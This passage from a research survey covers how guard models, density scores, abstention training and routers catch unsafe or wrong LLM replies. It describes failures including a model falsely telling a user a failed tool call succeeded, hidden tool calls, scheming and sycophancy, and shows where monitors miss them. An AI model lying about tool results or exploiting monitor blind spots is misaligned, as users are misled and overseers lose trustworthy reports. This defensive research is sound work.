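In one of the missing-tools conversations, a user asks for a gym playlist. The tool returns an error, but the model tells the user that the playlist is ready.

In the first four sets, the prompts differ from those in the training data. In the last three, the prompts come from the same source as the training prompts and only the replies are new, so a monitor can detect the difference only by using the reply.

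Feng and colleagues used an LLM to check samples of the test sets and the guard models' training data for the property that defined each failure. It detected the property in at least 92.8% of conversations from each test set. In the training data, it detected signs of controlling behaviour in 7.8% of conversations and of each other failure in under 3%, but Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to the LLM's mistakes. The web text used to train the base models probably described all seven failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because a model learns what counts as unsafe mainly from its later training.

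All seven failures are forms of unsafe conduct, which differs from incompetence because a model can get a sum wrong without misbehaving or write insecure code with great skill. MOOD therefore provides only indirect evidence about whether density scores predict incompetence. The missing-tools set is the most relevant, because the model has failed at the task as well as lied about it.

### Combining the scores

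Feng and colleagues tested several additions and alternatives to a single guard model. They took the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models, hoping the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations. They fine-tuned a language model on the safe conversations and computed perplexity over every token in a conversation, including the user's. To measure Mahalanobis distance, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's activations at the last token of each safe conversation. They also prompted general instruction-following models to rate conversations against written rules, or to rate their own uncertainty.

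They combined a guard model with a density score by adding the two:

combined score = guard score + λ × density score.

The weight λ matters because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances typically ran from 50 to 100, while guard scores were much smaller. The invented conversations below show what happens if λ is too large.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Total, λ = 0.1 | Total, λ = 0.5 |
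|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine safe chat | −4 | 60 | 2 | 26 |
| Unusual safe chat | −4 | 85 | 4.5 | 38.5 |
| Lie about a failed tool | −4 | 95 | 5.5 | 43.5 |
| Openly harmful reply | 3 | 60 | 9 | 33 |

With λ = 0.1, a threshold of 5 flags the lie and the harmful reply and lets both safe chats through. The guard score alone could not have separated the lie from the safe chats. With λ = 0.5, the unusual safe chat scores higher than the openly harmful reply, so any threshold that lets that chat through also misses the harmful reply.

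Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ for which adding a density score did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of harm. This rule needs no examples of the seven new failures, which had to be kept out of tuning for the test to be meaningful.

### Results at a 1% false positive rate

The table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. Each threshold flags 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe test conversations, or about 22.

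| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
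| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven new failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Feng and colleagues report averages over all eight sets, including the one for familiar harm. On the seven sets of new failures alone, the guard model caught 31.3%, and adding both density scores raised this to 39.2%. This gain is slightly larger than the gain in the published averages, but the combined monitor still missed about three in five failures.

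Most of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. Jailbreak recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, and scheming recall from 37.1% to 51.4%. On tool deception and insecure code, where the guard model was nearly useless, the best recall was 8.5% and all the others were below 3%.

The ensemble caught slightly fewer of the new failures than a single guard model, because its five members gave very similar scores. The rule-based ratings did even worse. The rating models occasionally gave a safe conversation a very low rating, which required a threshold so strict that the ratings caught nothing with five of the six base models. With Gemma 2 9B, however, they caught 14.7% of hidden tool calls, more than any other method.

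### Why each density score misses failures

Perplexity works best when much of the text is unusual. A gushing reply contains many unlikely words, which explains why perplexity helped with sycophancy. A lie about a tool may take up one short sentence in a long conversation, so it has little effect on the average surprise per token. Suppose ordinary tokens have a surprise score of 2. If 10 tokens in a 400-token conversation score 8, the average rises only to 2.15. If half the tokens in a 100-token conversation score only 4, the average rises to 3.

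How much Mahalanobis distance helps depends on what the activations record. Feng and colleagues plotted the activations of a guard model built on Qwen2.5 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, and found that familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay along much the same line, so the distance added little to the guard model's own score. Tool deception and insecure code lay further from the line, and the distance helped more in relative terms. But the relative gains overstate the improvement because recall started at almost nothing, rising from 0% to 3.2% on insecure code.

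Training can also remove the differences in activations that a distance measure relies on. A network that learns to separate safe from unsafe conversations may give similar activations to conversations that are quite different in other ways. The network that Li and colleagues trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks failed on dogs for the same reason.

Yet the distance worked better with the guard model's activations than with those of the original Gemma model. When Feng and colleagues used the original model's activations at the last token, average recall on the new failures was 32.1%, barely above the guard model's own 31.3%. With the guard model's activations, it was 38.1%. The more useful score therefore reflected the guard model's training on examples of harm as well as how unusual a conversation was.

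It may be impossible to find one distance measure that suits every kind of failure. Li and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on image classifiers, using only the feature directions that best separated familiar images from a given set of unusual ones. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of unusual images made detection worse on others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind will turn up.

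### Larger models and more varied training data

Larger Qwen2.5 guard models caught more of the new failures, with recall rising from 21.5% at 1.5 billion parameters to 28.5% at 32 billion. Adding both density scores to the smallest model raised its recall to 29.9%, slightly above that of the model more than 20 times its size. The 32-billion-parameter model was still better on familiar harm, at 88.6% against 84.2%.

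Feng and colleagues expect the improvement with size to continue, but their results for Gemma are less encouraging. With both density scores, recall on the new failures rose between the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter models, then fell from 39.2% to 33.3% with the 27-billion-parameter model. At that size, the two scores together added only 0.4 percentage points to the guard model's recall. They used the same training settings for every size and suggest that the largest model needed different ones. That may be right, but the evidence for the trend still comes mainly from one family of models.

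Commercial guard models are trained on far more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, and that variety may be enough for them to recognise new kinds. To find out, Feng and colleagues trained one guard model on the original data plus six of the seven failures, then tested it on the seventh. They compared it with six separate guard models, each trained on the original data and one of the six failures, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Both arrangements used the same training examples, so an advantage for the single model would suggest that variety itself helps.

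With Gemma 2 9B, the single model did much better than the six separate models on scheming (82% caught, against 58%) and hidden tool calls (41% against 24%). It did worse on jailbreaks (61% against 69%), and the results on the other four failures were close. Feng and colleagues conclude that varied data help with some failures but not reliably. Their comparison slightly disadvantages the single model, because it could flag only 1% of safe conversations, while the six separate models could flag 1% each and so up to 6% together.

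The same experiment suggests that extra training data helped more than density scores. A guard model trained on six of the seven failures caught 52% of the seventh, on average, compared with 39% for the original guard model with both density scores. The density scores were better on jailbreaks and slightly better on sycophancy and controlling behaviour, but far behind on scheming and both kinds of tool deception. Some of the extra data's advantage comes from the fact that training on one kind of tool deception helps with the other. Still, a developer with a limited budget would probably do better to collect examples of more kinds of failure first.

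### False alarms

Unusual conversations are often harmless, so flagging them can cause false alarms. To measure this, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the guard models' training data. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding perplexity raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and adding Mahalanobis distance raised it to 98.4%.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Gaussian lowered the rate to 7.6% and hardly changed recall on the new failures. This fix needs few examples, but developers can make it only after they have noticed the problem and checked that the conversations are harmless. They would have to repeat it for each new language, file format or hobby that sets off the detector. MOOD also contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so developers cannot use it to test whether the fix makes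 those harder to catch.

Even a 1% false positive rate produces many false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, and 0.1% of them are failures, spread evenly over MOOD's seven kinds. The monitor uses both density scores.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 1,000 | 392 |
| Everything else | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,382 |

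Only 392 of the 10,382 flags (3.8%) are correct. A reviewer would read about 26 flagged conversations to find each real failure, and 608 failures would go unflagged. The guard model alone would catch about 313 failures with the same number of false alarms, so adding the density scores catches about 79 more.

That assumes all the harmless conversations are of a familiar kind. If 1% of the million were harmless but in a language as unfamiliar as Swahili was here, the monitor would flag about 9,800 of those 10,000 conversations. False alarms would nearly double, and only about 2% of flags would be correct.

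A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also remove much of the benefit. When Feng and colleagues halved the false positive rate to 0.5%, average recall including familiar harm was 33.7% for the guard model and 35.5% with both density scores. These thresholds depend on about 11 safe conversations, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Whether 26 reviews per failure is acceptable depends on what the system does with flagged conversations. Running a second automatic check on 1% of conversations takes little compute, but blocking the replies would interrupt nearly 10,000 harmless conversations to stop 392 bad ones.

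### Modelling only acceptable prompts

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results with T3, a method that learns only from acceptable prompts. Like MOOD, its tests concern unsafe content. T3 converts about 40,000 safe prompts into vectors with three text-embedding models. For a new prompt, it calculates features such as whether the prompt falls in the neighbourhood of any safe prompt and how many such neighbourhoods contain it. It then measures how unusual this combination of features is among safe prompts.

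Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and counted how many safe prompts it also flagged. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, T3 flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 51.7% for the best competing system. But on six sets mostly of attacks and dangerous requests, the better of T3's two versions flagged 16% to 81% of safe prompts. Even the lowest of these is a very high false positive rate by MOOD's standard.

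Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap between T3's best results and MOOD's. In most of T3's tests, the safe prompts are instructions to an assistant and the harmful texts come from other collections. A detector can do well on OffensEval by telling social media posts apart from instructions, whether or not the posts are offensive. In MOOD, the sycophantic, scheming and controlling replies answer prompts from the same source as the safe conversations, so a detector can't use this shortcut.

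Two other tests in the same study support this explanation. The first used OR-Bench, which contains both toxic prompts and safe ones on sensitive subjects. T3 trained on the benchmark's own safe prompts, and at 95% recall it flagged at least 22% of the safe prompts held out for testing. Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, flagged 15%. For the second test, Ganguly and colleagues used HH-RLHF, treating the replies that human raters preferred as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. The replies in a pair often differed by only a few words, and the preferred ones also contained plenty of offensive language. No method did much better than guessing. Ganguly and colleagues attribute this to the contaminated safe set. It is true that a detector cannot learn what is acceptable from unacceptable examples, but real conversations may be just as hard to separate.

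T3 also benefits from processing many test prompts together, because two of its four kinds of feature depend on how close a prompt is to others in the test batch. Without those two, its false positive rate at 95% recall rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35% on the four datasets that Ganguly and colleagues checked. A batch of harmful test prompts contains many similar texts, but a live chatbot would receive a few harmful prompts among thousands of ordinary ones.

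T3 improves on plain Mahalanobis distance. On five of the six sets of attacks and dangerous requests, the plain distance had an AUROC below 0.5, so it usually ranked the harmful prompts as more ordinary than the safe ones. People can also defeat density scores by making harmful requests look ordinary, and Ganguly and colleagues found that subtle attacks were hard to detect with every method they tested.

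T3's results across languages need similar caution. Its AUROC stayed above 0.95 on harmful prompts in 14 languages from one benchmark, which Ganguly and colleagues take as evidence that harm has a similar signature in every language. But they compared these prompts with safe ones from a separate general collection. A detector that flagged all Polish or Hindi text could also do well on such a test, and MOOD's Swahili conversations show that a detector can easily make this mistake.

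### Reading the reply as well

The reply can resolve an ambiguity in the prompt. A question about how to "kill a child" may come from a programmer who wants to stop a child process (a program started by another program), and a reply full of computer commands makes this clear. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) describes a detector that uses both the prompt and the reply.

PROOD needs a named category, such as "impossible to answer". An LLM writes 200 prompts that fit the category and 200 that do not, and the chatbot answers them all. PROOD turns each prompt and reply into a vector *Z*, fits one Gaussian to the matching pairs and another to the rest, and scores a new pair by

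log [*p*(*Z* | matching) / *p*(*Z* | not matching)].

This has the form of the ratio Li and colleagues recommend. A full covariance matrix failed completely with so few examples, so PROOD keeps only the variance in each dimension and the covariance between matching dimensions of the prompt and the reply. It can update its score after every token, so it may reach a decision before the reply is finished.

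On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests that Tint says are disguised with junk text, PROOD had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.82 for an earlier method that read only the prompts. Tint suggests that PROOD did better because the replies contained no junk text.

Another of Tint's tests comes closer to measuring competence than anything in MOOD or T3. It uses 560 prompts that an LLM cannot answer without tools, such as a request for the current weather in Berlin, and 300 ordinary instructions. PROOD separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.99. At 95% recall, it flagged 1.8% of the ordinary instructions, or about five.

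But PROOD had an easier task than MOOD's monitors. Tint specified the kind of problem it had to detect and gave it examples to learn from, while MOOD's monitors had to catch failures without a description of them. The two groups of prompts also came from different datasets, as in most of T3's tests. Tint's labels describe the prompts, not whether the replies were wrong, so the test counts the Berlin question as one to flag even if the chatbot correctly replies that it cannot check live weather.

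## Declining to answer, and guarantees on the answers that remain

If chatbots reliably declined questions they could not answer, such as what the weather is in Berlin right now, a separate detector for such questions would be unnecessary. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models decline without help. It draws on 20 datasets and contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions of six kinds, along with answerable ones that a model should not decline. The examples below are invented.

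| Kind of question | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | How many people will live on Mars in 2200? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Answer may have changed since training | Who is the world chess champion? |
| Depends on personal views | Is it better to live in a city? |
| Missing facts | Sam gives away half his apples. How many are left? |
| Unclear intent | What time does the game start? |

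A reply counts as abstention if it admits ignorance, expresses uncertainty or points out what is missing. For example, if a user has a vet's dose per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, the model should ask how much the dog weighs.

Models declined to answer nearly everything in one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost none of the unanswerable questions in MediQ, a medical set. On average, a Llama model with 405 billion parameters was hardly better at declining than one with 8 billion.

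### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even in mathematics and science, which such training targets. Giving one of the models more reasoning tokens made it more accurate on answerable questions, but it did not decline unanswerable ones more often, and on some datasets it declined them less often.

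The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but do not use it to abstain. A system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) that described when to decline helped both kinds of model without making them decline many more answerable questions.

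Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward is the cause. Reasoning training usually rewards only right answers, so it encourages guessing, as most tests do. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried giving 1 point for success, 0 for an error and an amount *c* in between for a safe fallback, such as "I don't know". A model then scores higher on average if it answers only when its chance of success is above *c*, as in Chow's rule.

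This simple reward often failed in practice. In a maze where an agent could head for a difficult goal or an easy safe square, a reward of 0.4 for the safe square soon led the agent to go there every time. An agent that rarely reaches the goal does better by playing safe, and once it always plays safe, it never learns to reach the goal. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximise

(1 − *c*) log P(success) + *c* log(1 − P(error)).

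The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that has almost stopped succeeding still has a strong incentive to attempt an answer. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The model declined at least 73% of the problems, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong. Reasoning training therefore need not make models worse at declining.

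### Results for 2026 models

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, ran AbstentionBench on newer commercial models. GPT-5.2 declined 68% of unanswerable mathematics problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 each declined 62%. None of them declined an answerable problem. The original benchmark also labelled a question unanswerable if its answer had changed after the training data of the models in the 2025 study ended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 73% of these questions, GPT-5.2 36% and Gemini 3 20%. These figures may be unfair to the newer models, which may know the new answers.

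A high abstention rate does not show that a model declines the right questions. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, gave eight models 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each with the option to abstain. When they replaced the right answer with another wrong one, abstention rose by only 5 percentage points on average.

| Model | Abstained, right answer present | Abstained, right answer removed |
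|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

The published figures imply that Sol picked the right answer about 57% of the time when it was among the options, and nearly always picked a wrong one when it wasn't. Astra was much more cautious. When the right answer was included, Astra picked it about 34% of the time, picked a wrong one about 3% of the time, and abstained on the rest. But when the right answer was removed, it still picked a wrong one 26% of the time. LLMs wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed them, so some of the "wrong" options may be defensible.

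Models also differ widely when they recall facts without options to choose from. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) measures how often a model answers wrongly, as a share of all the questions it fails to get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and declined only about 10%. Gemini 4 Carbon's results imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Only about 7% of the answers Carbon gave were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable's.

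### Training a model to emit confidence tokens

A model that declines on its own applies a threshold that the developer cannot easily adjust. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, developed Self-REF, which produces a confidence score and lets developers set the threshold. It trains a model to end each answer with one of two new tokens, meaning confident or unconfident.

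The model first answers a set of training questions. The researchers add the confident token to its right answers and the unconfident token to its wrong ones, then train the model on the results. They leave the wrong answers themselves out of the learning signal, so the model learns to mark them without learning to produce them. When the trained model answers a new question, its score is

P(confident) / [P(confident) + P(unconfident)].

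If the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. When the score is below a chosen threshold, the system declines to answer or passes the question to a larger model.

Chuang and colleagues paired an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with the 70-billion-parameter version and measured what share of questions had to go to the larger model for the pair to match that model's accuracy. The next-best method after theirs was usually to use the probability that a trained small model assigned to its own answer.

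| Test | Self-REF | Answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from 57 subjects) | 39% | 90% |
| OpenbookQA (science questions) | 49% | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65% | 70% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 40% | 80% |

The comparison favours the pair somewhat, because the small model was trained on questions from the same test and the large one was not. Self-REF also lost some of its advantage on unfamiliar questions. When the small Llama model was trained on OpenbookQA and then tested on MMLU, the share of questions it had to pass to the large model rose from about 40% to 70%. Chuang and colleagues call the loss slight, which is fair for the Mistral model they also tested, where the share rose from 70% to 75%, but not for Llama.

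Self-REF was tested on rejection with multiple-choice questions, half of which had the correct option removed. It had not been trained on questions without a correct option, but it identified them better than the four competing methods. On MMLU, its scores were less accurate as probabilities than answer probability, with a Brier score of 0.320 compared with 0.206, although they were much better for routing.

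### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A developer who picks a threshold by trial and error has no guarantee about errors on future queries. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) provides such a guarantee for a router that chooses between Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-4, which cost an average of $0.0013 and $0.0319 per query, respectively.

The router decides before either model has answered. A text-embedding model turns the query into 768 numbers, and a simple statistical classifier uses them to estimate the chance that Mixtral is safe to use. A violation occurs when the router sends a query to Mixtral, Mixtral gets it wrong and GPT-4 would have got it right. If both models would have failed, there is no violation, because choosing the cheaper one did no harm. The violation rate is the share of queries sent to Mixtral that are violations. It can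 be much lower than the selective risk, which also counts queries that both models would get wrong.

Uddin and Bauer set the threshold with calibration data, which consists of queries held out of the classifier's training for which they know how both models did. For each possible threshold, they count the queries the router would send to Mixtral (*n*) and the violations among them (*k*). The observed rate *k*/*n* may be low by luck, so they compute a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the true rate at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer violations in *n* queries would be only δ. They then choose the lowest threshold whose bound is at most α, the violation rate they are willing to tolerate.

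Suppose the router accepts 100 calibration queries for the cheap model, with no violations. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 3%, even though the observed rate is zero. One violation would raise the bound to 4.7%, and observing none in 1,000 queries would lower it to 0.3%.

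The procedure guarantees that the true violation rate exceeds α with probability at most δ. If developers repeated it many times with fresh calibration data, no more than a fraction δ of their thresholds would break the limit. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is uncalibrated or inaccurate, but a poor classifier will send fewer queries to the cheap model.

A Clopper–Pearson bound applies to a threshold chosen in advance, but the router's search tries many, and one might pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer rely on the violation rate falling as the threshold rises, which it did in over 99% of steps on both tests. They also mention a stricter search that does not require this.

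The router was tested on GSM8K and MMLU with δ = 10%. The validation-tuned baseline follows the common practice of using the lowest threshold that meets the limit on a separate validation set, with no margin for sampling error.

| Test and limit (α) | Method | Sent to Mixtral | Violation rate | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 30% | Conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Validation-tuned | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
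| MMLU, 20% | Conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, 20% | Validation-tuned | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

The validation-tuned baseline exceeded the limit on GSM8K and met it on MMLU. The GSM8K result comes from a single random split, in which the baseline sent roughly 670 test queries to Mixtral. At that sample size, chance alone could easily move the rate by nearly two percentage points, so the baseline's true rate may be below 30%. The baseline is still unreliable, because a threshold that only just meets the limit on one sample will often exceed it on the next.

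The limits are loose. Sending every MMLU query to Mixtral would have given a violation rate of about 21.6%, and the conformal router lowered this by only 2.5 percentage points. On GSM8K, more than a quarter of the queries the router sent to Mixtral got a wrong answer that GPT-4 would have avoided.

A stricter limit would require a better classifier. If Mixtral is safe for a share π of all queries, the router can meet the limit only if it accepts safe queries at least *C* times as readily as unsafe ones, where

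*C* = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

On MMLU, π is 0.784, so a 20% limit requires a ratio of only 1.1, while a 5% limit requires 5.2. The classifier's AUROC was 0.68 on MMLU and 0.58 on GSM8K. A classifier that weak could reach a ratio of 5 on only a small share of queries, if any, so most of the savings would disappear.

### When the mix of queries changes

The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and deployment queries are distributed as if they had been shuffled together and split at random into two sets. Distribution shift breaks this assumption.

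Suppose the queries that a router accepts are of two types, and the model gets 1% of the first type and 20% of the second type wrong. During calibration, 90% of the accepted queries are of the first type, so the overall error rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%.

With 29 errors among 1,000 accepted calibration queries, the 95% upper bound is about 4%, and the developer can promise an error rate below 5%. Later, the product attracts different users and the mix becomes even:

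0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 20% = 10.5%.

The error rate is now more than twice the promised limit. Neither the threshold nor the model's error rate on each type of query has changed, so checking either would not reveal the problem.

The guarantee covers only the average, so it held even though people who sent the second type of query had a 20% error rate. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge both problems. For the first, they suggest adjusting the threshold as results come in, but someone would have to keep checking whether the answers are right.

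### Using unlabelled inputs to decide where to abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that does not need exchangeability. In their framework, PQ learning, the learner gets labelled examples from a training distribution P and unlabelled inputs from the distribution Q that it will face in use. Q can be anything, and in a version of the result an adversary may pick the test inputs one by one. The learner produces a classifier and a rule for which inputs to reject. With probability at least 1 − δ,

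(share of P inputs rejected) + (share of Q inputs accepted and misclassified) ≤ ε.

Without the first part, a classifier could satisfy the second by rejecting everything. The second part is weaker than a limit on selective risk because it counts errors as a share of all Q inputs, including rejected ones. A classifier that accepted 1% of Q inputs and got them all wrong would have an error of only 1%.

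Their algorithm, Rejectron, looks for rival classifiers that fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new inputs. For example, suppose the right label is "yes" for every number inside some unknown interval. The training data contain "yes" at 3 and 7, and "no" at 0 and 10. The first classifier labels numbers from 3 to 7 "yes". If many new inputs lie between 8 and 9, a rival that labels numbers from 3 to 9 "yes" fits the training data just as well but gives those inputs the opposite label. Rejectron rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then looks for another rival. It stops when no rival disagrees with the first classifier on more than a small share of the remaining inputs. It never rejects 5, because every interval that contains 3 and 7 also contains 5.

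This works because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. If the first classifier were wrong about many of the accepted inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs, and the search could not have stopped.

The learner needs a batch of inputs from deployment before it can decide which to reject, so it suits a nightly review of uploaded images better than a chatbot that has to reply at once. Goldwasser and colleagues show that every method needs such a batch, because an adversary who finds one error can repeat that input indefinitely.

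PQ learning also needs far more data than ordinary learning theory requires, with the number of labelled examples roughly proportional to *d*/ε² rather than *d*/ε, where *d* measures how flexible the classifier is. For a simple classifier with *d* = 10, 100,000 labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones guarantee only that it rejects no more than about 10% of inputs like its training data and misclassifies no more than about 20% of new ones (with δ = 5%).

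The share of new inputs the learner may reject is limited to the rejection rate on P plus the total variation distance between P and Q, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. A learner facing entirely unfamiliar inputs may therefore reject them all. The main result also assumes that the right label for a given input never changes and that some classifier of the chosen kind gets every label right.

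### Stopping partway through a task

A robot or a driverless car makes a sequence of decisions, and one bad decision can lead it into situations it was not trained for. Goel and colleagues extended PQ learning to such tasks in 2026. Their learner imitates an expert. It receives the situations the expert faced and the actions the expert took in the training environment, but only the situations in the new environment. For example, dashcam footage from a new city shows the road but does not record the steering.

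SeqRejectron picks a small set of "validators", alternative policies that also fit the expert's recorded actions. The learner acts as long as the validators agree with it, and stops or hands over to the expert at the first disagreement. For policies that choose actions at random, the method adds up the differences at each step and stops when the total exceeds a set limit. It guarantees that the learner rarely stops in the training environment, and that in the new one the learner performs nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The number of validators does not grow with the length of the task.

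Goel and colleagues tested a simplified version, to which the proofs do not fully apply, on five simulated tasks. Each learner trained on 30 demonstrations, then faced a change such as a heavier pendulum or weaker motors. The table shows how much handing over to the expert closed the gap between the unaided learner's performance and the expert's.

| Task | Gap closed | Handovers in the training environment |
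|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 99.8% | 2.4% |
| Crazy Climber | 98% | 6.2% |
| Freeway | 89% | 2.4% |
| Space Invaders | 61% | 3.5% |
| Two-legged walker | 51% | 1.6% |

Choosing the validators carefully mattered only on the pendulum task. On the other four tasks, a random set of validators or a simple vote among many policies did about as well.

The method helped much less when the change did not produce unfamiliar situations soon enough. When the researchers shoved the walker once at the start, handing control to the expert closed none of the gap, because the situations that followed looked like those in training. In a version of Space Invaders, the expert took over so late that the result was worse than if the learner had continued alone.

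SeqRejectron also needs recordings of an expert in the new environment, which may not exist before deployment. It does not limit how often the learner stops there, so after a large change the learner may hand over to an expert in nearly every episode. The analysis assumes that an expert can take over at any moment without penalty.

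## Cascades that pass questions from a small model to a larger one

Unlike Uddin and Bauer's router, a cascade lets the cheap model answer before deciding whether to call the expensive one. With two models, it works as follows:

1. The small model answers the question.
2. The system scores that answer, for example by the probability the small model gave it.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, the system returns the small model's answer.
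4. If it doesn't, the large model answers the question afresh, and the system returns that answer.

If a call to the small model costs *c*₁ and a call to the large one costs *c*₂, a cascade that escalates a share *D* of questions costs an average of *c*₁ + *D* × *c*₂ per question.

### When escalation is worth its cost

Suppose the small model's answer has probability *p*₁ of being right and the large model's answer would have probability *p*₂. Let a wrong answer cost 1, and let a call to the large model cost *c* on the same scale. Keeping the small model's answer costs 1 − *p*₁ on average, and escalating costs (1 − *p*₂) + *c*. Escalating is cheaper when

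(1 − *p*₂) + *c* < 1 − *p*₁, which rearranges to *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*.

The cost of the small model's call doesn't affect the decision to defer, because the system has already incurred it. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* that no other rule has a lower expected cost.

If a wrong answer does 100 units of damage and a call to the large model costs 20, then *c* is 0.2, and the system should escalate only if that raises the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. A question with *p*₁ = 0.3 and *p*₂ = 0.4 should stay with the small model, even though its answer is probably wrong, because escalating adds only 10 points. Escalating adds 35 points when *p*₁ = 0.6 and *p*₂ = 0.95, so the system should send that question to the large model even though the small model is probably right.

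Chow's rule is the special case in which the second decision-maker never errs. Setting *p*₂ = 1 gives *p*₁ < 1 − *c*, a threshold on the first model's confidence.

### A worked example with 1,000 questions

The table shows how two invented models do on the same 1,000 questions.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 650 | 50 |
| Small model wrong | 200 | 100 |

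A call to the small model costs 1 unit and a call to the large one costs 20. The last column adds 100 units for every wrong answer.

| Policy | Calls to large model | Accuracy | Cost of calls | Cost including errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always small | 0 | 70% | 1,000 | 31,000 |
| Always large | 1,000 | 85% | 20,000 | 35,000 |
| Escalate a random 30% | 300 | 74.5% | 7,000 | 32,500 |
| Escalate every small-model error | 300 | 90% | 7,000 | 17,000 |
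| Perfect escalation | 200 | 90% | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Random escalation and escalating every error use the same number of calls, so the gap of 15.5 percentage points comes entirely from which questions the system escalates. Once errors are penalized, random escalation is worse than never escalating, because it gains an average of only 15 points per escalated question and needs 20 to break even.

The last two policies answer more questions correctly than the large model alone, because they keep the small model's answers to the 50 questions that only it gets right. Perfect escalation also avoids 100 calls to the large model on questions that neither model can answer.

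No real system can use either policy, because both require knowing which answers are wrong. Suppose instead that a signal escalates 150 of the 200 questions that only the large model gets right, 60 of the 100 that neither model gets right, 10 of the 50 that only the small model gets right, and 80 of the 650 that both get right. The large model again receives 300 calls, and the total cost is 7,000 units, about a third of the cost of sending it every question. Accuracy is 84%, compared with 85% for the large model alone.

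Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found in *FrugalGPT* that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was right on about 6% of a set of financial headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. Their cascade tried GPT-J first, then a second cheap model, then GPT-4, and a small trained network scored each answer. The cascade matched the best single model on three datasets at 59% to 98% lower cost, at March 2023 prices. The scoring network needed labelled examples similar to the questions it would score in use. Later methods relax this requirement. For example, *C3PO* (Valkanas, 2025) sets up cascades for reasoning problems without any labels.

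### When the small model's confidence is enough

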